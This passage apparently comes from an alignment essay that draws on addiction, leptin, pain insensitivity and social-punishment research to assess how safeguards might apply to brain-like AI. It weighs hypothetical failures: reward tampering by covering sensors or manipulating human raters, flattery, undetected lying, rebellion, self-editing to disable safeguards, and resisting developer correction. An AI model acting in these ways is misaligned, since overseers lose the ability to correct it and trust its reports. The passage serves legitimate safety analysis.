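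Some conclusions need fewer premises than others. We would need all four to expect a treatment that works on patients to work on an AI. But a single clear case can show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, whatever its cause. Likewise, an AI that gambled away its owner's savings would be harmful even if it had nothing in common with a human gambler.

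## The brain's safeguards and whether an AI could have them

Most people who drink, gamble or take opioids for pain never become addicted, and most people check a locked door only once. Human motivation seems to have safeguards that usually keep any one desire from taking over. A brain-like AI would have them only if its developers built them in or something in its circumstances had the same effect.

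### Drives that satiate

A thirsty person stops wanting water after a few glasses. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the equations of reinforcement learning. In their model, the body has a set point for everything it regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

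r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple version with one need, D is the square of the distance from the set point. Someone who is three portions short of food has a D of 9. The first portion brings D down to 4, for a reward of 5. The second portion earns 3 and the third earns 1. A fourth would take the person past the set point, so its reward would be −1. An agent that got 5 points for every portion would never have a reason to stop.

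With two needs, the same version of the formula becomes:

D = √(food⁴ + water⁴)

Here "food" and "water" are the distances from the two set points. If the hungry person is also four glasses short of water, the first portion of food gives a reward of only 1.9, while a glass of water gives 5.6, so the person drinks first. Animals' needs compete in this way; hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour. An agent with several drives like these would get less reward if it pursued one for long and neglected the rest.

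An agent rewarded for moving its body closer to its set points would gain nothing by making itself hungry in order to enjoy eating, because it would lose as much reward getting hungry as it gained by eating. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if such an agent discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps its body closest to the set points. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so a month of starvation followed by a feast would be as good as eating regularly.

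In one of their simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 steps from their set point, with no information about which states were dangerous. None of them strayed further than 61 steps in 1,500 moves. But each move took an agent only one step, so it could always turn back, whereas a powerful AI might do irreversible damage with its first mistake.

This safeguard fails when something is rewarding whether or not the body needs it. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. With a bonus of 2, the fourth portion earns 1 instead of −1, so the person eats it. The fifth earns −1 even with the bonus, so the person stops after four portions, one too many. Consumption still has a limit here, unlike in Redish's model of drugs.

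The brain also has to estimate what food will do before the body digests it. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both satisfied their thirst. Artificial sweeteners may appeal to people because the brain judges food partly by taste.

### People without leptin

Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the body's fat stores. Farooqi and O'Rahilly (2026), in *Hypothalamic obesity*, explain that when leptin falls, circuits in the hypothalamus increase hunger. People with congenital leptin deficiency inherit a fault that leaves them without working leptin, so their hypothalamus reacts as if they were starving, however much fat they store. They are intensely hungry from the first year of life, find food highly rewarding and develop severe obesity.

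Daily injections of leptin can reverse much of this. In *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, Yupanqui-Lozno, Huertas-Quintero and colleagues (2025) treated two women in their twenties and let them eat as much as they liked. In a year, one went from 133 to 85 kilograms and the other from 131 to 105. The study had no comparison group, and its food records look unreliable, since they put both women below 1,600 calories a day before treatment. But *When Leptin Is Not There* reports similar results in three other treated adults, who each lost between 47 and 77 kilograms in 18 months.

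Leptin also seems to affect how the brain responds to food a person likes. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes brain scans of two patients looking at pictures of food. Before leptin treatment, activity in part of the striatum rose with how much they liked the food, whether or not they had just eaten. After treatment, it rose with liking only when they were fasting. Two patients are very few, but the result fits the idea that satiety normally stops a liked food from being tempting.

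Leptin doesn't help everyone who is always hungry. Some people make plenty of it but have a faulty receptor, and *Leptin Receptor b (LEPRb) Mutations Disrupt Hypothalamic Control of the Reproductive Axis* reports that even very large doses do nothing for them. Farooqi and O'Rahilly report that a drug that acts later in the same circuit does work. They also describe people whose leptin shows up in blood tests but has no effect on the body. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* notes that leptin is usually already high in common obesity. An engineer who wanted to know whether an AI's drive could be satisfied would therefore have to check whether the agent stops, not just whether the "enough" signal was sent.

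### Satiation in artificial agents

A programmer can fairly easily give an AI a drive that satiates by rewarding it for approaching a target instead of for getting as much as possible. Prasad's checking agents showed the benefit on a small scale, since they looped endlessly only when a large bonus for checking never shrank. The target should be a range, because an agent with an exact target may work forever to remove the last trace of error, like the hospital robot that never stopped cleaning. Human body weight may also have a set range instead of a single set point, according to a proposal that Farooqi and O'Rahilly mention.

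Telling an AI to stay within limits is less reliable. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models long-running tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target or balancing two goals. The models often did well at first, then began to increase one quantity without limit and seldom recovered. They seemed to understand the instructions, but the limit existed only in the text they had read, and nothing became less rewarding to them as they passed it. Newer models may do better.

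*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises the related concern that a model that protects living things in obvious dilemmas might choose to destroy an ecosystem when given a quota, threatened with decommissioning, or told to treat one metric as its sole objective. The instruction to pursue a single metric removes the kind of competition between needs that keeps a hungry and thirsty person's behavior balanced.

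Drives that satiate also make an agent cautious. In the food example, two guaranteed portions earn 8, while a coin toss between one portion and three earns 7 on average. A reader of Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* wanted to use this caution to make AI safe, citing *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that could get most of what it wanted from a modest, guaranteed payment would have little reason to gamble on taking over the world.

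Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks such an AI how to stop someone else's dangerous AI. The AI could give advice that sounds good but isn't, collect its payment and suffer the disaster later. If it cares too much about the disaster to do that, it will compare honest advice with rebellion. People may ignore honest advice, so if that gives it a lower chance of success than a rebellion with a 50 per cent chance, even a cautious AI would do better to rebel. The reader answered that a cautious AI would settle for a likely reduction in the danger and wouldn't insist on removing it.

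The reader's answer works only if people would probably follow the AI's advice. Byrnes's objection is strongest in an emergency, when the AI has no safe option. In ordinary work the AI would usually have a safe option, and a drive that satiates should make rebellion less attractive. It wouldn't make the AI honest, though, because flattery can be a very safe way to get reward.

### Pain as a lifelong correction

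Learned values can be wrong, and innate reactions such as pain correct them throughout life. A child who has learned that a stove is harmless will learn otherwise the first time they touch it when it is hot. Without pain, there is no negative prediction error, and the mistake can last.

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. A genetic fault had disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerves need. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. The older ones knew what should hurt, and even acted as if in pain after football tackles. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and most had fractures or bone infections that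 nobody noticed at the time.

The research began with another boy, who performed dangerous stunts in the street and died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. Cox and colleagues present him as someone who never learned to avoid serious risks. They may be right, but many boys who feel pain also take serious risks, and he may have been paid to take them.

Explanation can replace part of what pain does. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a genetic study, describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby but had stopped by age five, after her family taught her and reasoned with her. But when she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook it for an infection and didn't X-ray it for weeks. People use pain to learn what is dangerous and to notice when they are injured. A parent can explain what is dangerous, but explanation can't reveal an injury that nobody has noticed. The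 National Library of Medicine's *congenital insensitivity to pain* says that repeated injuries often shorten the lives of people with the condition.

Other people can supply some of the missing checks. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a psychiatric patient who did not feel pain. Staff were relying on signs of distress, so they did not recognise how serious the patient's self-harm was until it had become life-threatening. Rangith recommends scheduled physical examinations and early limits on access to hazards, whatever the patient reports feeling.

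Like the older children, an AI that had read about every kind of harm but had no reaction to causing it would know the rules but need someone else to notice the damage. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares pain to a market, which can bankrupt a firm however good its internal plans look. Both give crude feedback that clever reasoning can't remove.

Byrnes's model suggests one reason why people struggle to reason themselves out of pain. The brainstem and hypothalamus have their own sensory processing, separate from the cortex. Vision, for example, goes to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes defends this duplication and says he would build it into an AI, since innate reactions can't rely on learned concepts. Another advantage for AI safety is that the learning system can't change the judgement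 of a separate, innate evaluator by redefining its own concepts. However, a simple evaluator can recognise a burn but not a fraud, so it would miss most of what we want an AI to avoid.

### Correcting too much and too little

Continual correction helps only while the signal behind it is right. Byrnes asks whether to keep correcting an AI's concept of honesty or to stop at some point, and the same dilemma applies to any corrective signal.

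Humans can go wrong by learning from a misleading reward or by avoiding the experiences that would correct them. Someone who takes heroin keeps getting a strong reward that no longer has much to do with their welfare, and their values change accordingly. Someone bitten by a dog as a child may avoid all dogs for decades and so never learn that most are harmless. Prasad's anxious agents likewise kept away from a goal that had become safe.

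Byrnes used to associate stopping the corrections with a less ruthless AI. He now thinks that stopping them produces things like phobias and caution, and that kindness has to come from rewarding the right thing in the first place.

He describes a second dilemma about values in general. If developers permanently fix some of an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they rule out moral progress and may make the AI brittle when its understanding of the world changes. If they fix nothing, they can't predict what it will want after its understanding changes. Keeping the AI away from new technology would only delay the problem, because it could change its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

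Here too, Byrnes leans towards the open-ended option, since people already live that way. That is somewhat reassuring, but human values change over generations, which gives other people time to object. An AI that thought a hundred times faster could go through a comparable change before its developers had time to respond.

### Keeping the reward signal out of reach

Nobody can produce a large burst of dopamine just by deciding to. A person has to eat, win or meet a friend, and innate circuits then determine the reward. Imagining a meal may be pleasant, but it doesn't end hunger. If it did, people could starve without feeling hungry.

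Drugs and electrodes show what can happen when people get past this barrier. Access matters too. Anaesthetists handle powerful opioids every day, and American studies have repeatedly found that they are overrepresented among doctors in addiction treatment. Access may not be the whole explanation, since some may have chosen the speciality because the drugs interested them.

The human barrier has also weakened as people have learned more chemistry, even though their brains have hardly changed. Chewing coca leaves delivers cocaine slowly and in small amounts. Chemists purified the drug in the nineteenth century, and smoking it delivers a large dose to the brain within seconds.

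There are three places to interfere with an AI's reward: the stored number that represents it, the program that computes it, and the sensors that supply the program with information. People have interfered with their own equivalents of all three. Cocaine acts on the reward signal, appetite drugs change how rewarding food is, and sweeteners trigger the tongue's sweetness receptors without sugar.

Engineers can protect the number and the program by running them on a separate computer that the AI can't write to. This is ordinary security work, although it gets harder if the AI's job is to maintain the company's computers. The sensors are harder to protect because they have to be where the AI acts. An AI rewarded for a clean room can cover the camera. If its reward depends on what people say about it, those people are its sensors, and it can influence them by talking to them.

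### Foresight and self-binding

People who expect to be tempted can use self-binding, which means acting before the temptation arrives, for example by leaving their credit card at home or asking a friend to hide their cigarettes. In the earlier example of discounting, someone sincerely planned to abstain from a drug but gave in on the day, when the drug was worth 10 to them and better health only 6. If they had handed over a deposit worth 5 while they still meant to abstain, and taking the drug meant losing it immediately, the drug would have been worth only 5, less than better health, and they would have abstained.

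In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a scheme like this with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could pay into a savings account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account signed up. Even so, the whole group offered it was about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference.

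Binding oneself in advance has a real but small effect, mostly because few people choose to do it. It also depends on someone else keeping the restriction in place when the person objects. The woman who gave relatives control of her electrode later demanded it back. The person must also be able to act on what they foresee, which many patients with prefrontal damage find difficult.

Standard artificial agents don't need protection from this kind of temptation. They discount future rewards by the same factor at every step, so the reward they prefer a week ahead is still the one they prefer on the day. A brain-like AI might have a different reason to bind itself, because it would keep learning and could predict that some experience would change its values. Byrnes hopes such an AI would use foresight to protect what it cares about.

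Byrnes tests this hope in his notes by imagining an AI that wants people to feel blissful and also wants to follow social norms. It might shift the norms a little at a time, without ever breaking one, until they allowed it to drug everyone. He replies to himself that the AI, because it values norms, could notice this pattern and object to it. Human cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. He concludes that this failure could easily happen in practice, though preventing it isn't hopeless in principle.

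Self-binding has a serious drawback in a machine. A smoker who locks the cigarettes away is protecting a considered wish, but an AI that locks in its present values is also protecting them from its developers, who may have discovered that the values are wrong. Developers want an AI that guards against accidents and tampering but accepts legitimate correction. All three would change what the AI wants, so it would need a reason to welcome correction.

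### Other people

People also restrain one another by disapproving, punishing and refusing to give power. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter measured the effect of punishment with 240 students, who played in groups of four. Each student had 20 units of money and could put any amount into a shared project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. Contributions rose from round to round when students could pay to fine one another, and fell when they couldn't. No two students played together more than once, so they weren't protecting a reputation with future partners.

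When people divide money in experiments, they tend to give less if the other person has no power. The second player can reject the split in the Ultimatum Game but not in the Dictator Game. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled many ultimatum experiments in 2004 and found an average offer of about 40 per cent. Christoph Engel pooled dictator experiments in 2011 and found an average of about 28 per cent. Secrecy can reduce giving further. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a Dictator Game in 1994 in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, nearly two-thirds of the players gave nothing.

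Fear of other people's reactions explains a good part of the generosity in these games, but some people give even when nobody can respond or find out. The sums were small, and the players had power for only a few minutes after a lifetime among people who could punish them.

### Whether restraint survives unequal power

Byrnes kept changing his mind for a long time about whether social restraint would work on an AI far more powerful than people. In his notes, he presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

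The pessimist starts with Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power or no social contact often start behaving badly or erratically, so even sincere pride may need occasional real approval and blame.

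The optimist replies that pride doesn't require an audience that could find out what someone did. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character into admiring them. Byrnes also notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily disagree with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. He therefore seems to care more about being an honest person than about avoiding disapproval.

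The optimist's human example is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This example is weak because Lee faced elections, courts and foreign governments, and his government held some political opponents for years without trial.

The optimist finally suggests that if people do need occasional real approval to stay decent, researchers could find out why and adjust that setting in an AI. The pessimist doubts this, because the need may come from the dilemma about correction. If real people keep correcting an AI's pride, a powerful AI can manipulate them, but if they stop, its idea of what they would approve of may drift. This seems to be the pessimist's best argument, and Byrnes doesn't answer it.

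He concludes that some motives can survive extreme inequality, but only under certain conditions. He puts most hope in pride that grows out of something the AI already values for its own sake, such as understanding. The games modestly support his view, since some people give even in secret. His evidence from introspection is harder to use, because he formed his scruples among equals and has never had the power to lie without risk.

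Both sides agree that fear of getting caught isn't enough to make an AI safe. A cautious AI with no concern for people would behave well until it had a plan it was confident in. Developers who relied on punishment would see years of good behaviour and couldn't tell from the behaviour alone whether the AI cared about people or was only being cautious.

### Copying, self-editing and outgrowing overseers

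A person has one body, can't rewrite their own brain, and never becomes vastly more capable than everyone else. An AI might have none of these limits.

Copying an AI would make satiation a weaker safeguard. If each copy has its own set point, a thousand copies would seek a thousand times as much in total, even though each would stop at a reasonable amount. Engineers could set one target for all the copies together, but then the copies would have to share accurate information about how much they had. Punishment would also be much less effective, since shutting down one copy does little to an AI that cares only about its goal and has other copies to pursue it. And a copy restored from an old backup would lack any corrections its developers had made since then.

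An AI that can edit its own code could disable any safeguard written in it. If it were three portions short of its set point, it could earn a reward of 9 without any food by lowering the set point to its current level. It could also remove a barrier around its reward signal or cancel a commitment. As with the robot that knew about the wire, an agent that ranked plans by forecast reward would make such changes at once. An agent that judged plans by its present values would see no benefit in moving its set point, because it would still be three portions short of the old one.

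Byrnes thinks the social motives he proposes would survive an AI editing itself if they worked at all, though he admits he hasn't thought about it carefully. An AI that was proud of its honesty would not want to build a dishonest successor, but it could still build one by mistake if it misunderstood how its own motives worked.

People have begun to change their own drives in a small way. Farooqi and O'Rahilly write that new obesity drugs are transforming the health of people with common obesity, and many people take them because they want to want less food. They are acting on a considered wish to weaken an innate drive, and most people would call the result an improvement. An AI might likewise remove a drive that its developers had given it for their own protection, and regard that as an improvement too.

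If an AI outgrew its overseers, social restraint would weaken most. People couldn't punish misconduct they didn't detect, shame an AI that didn't need them, or withhold power it had already taken. Their corrections would also become less reliable as the AI's work became harder to judge. Barriers around the reward signal would last only until the AI found a gap the engineers had missed. A drive that satiates doesn't need outside enforcement, so greater ability alone wouldn't remove it, provided the sensors still measured the right thing.
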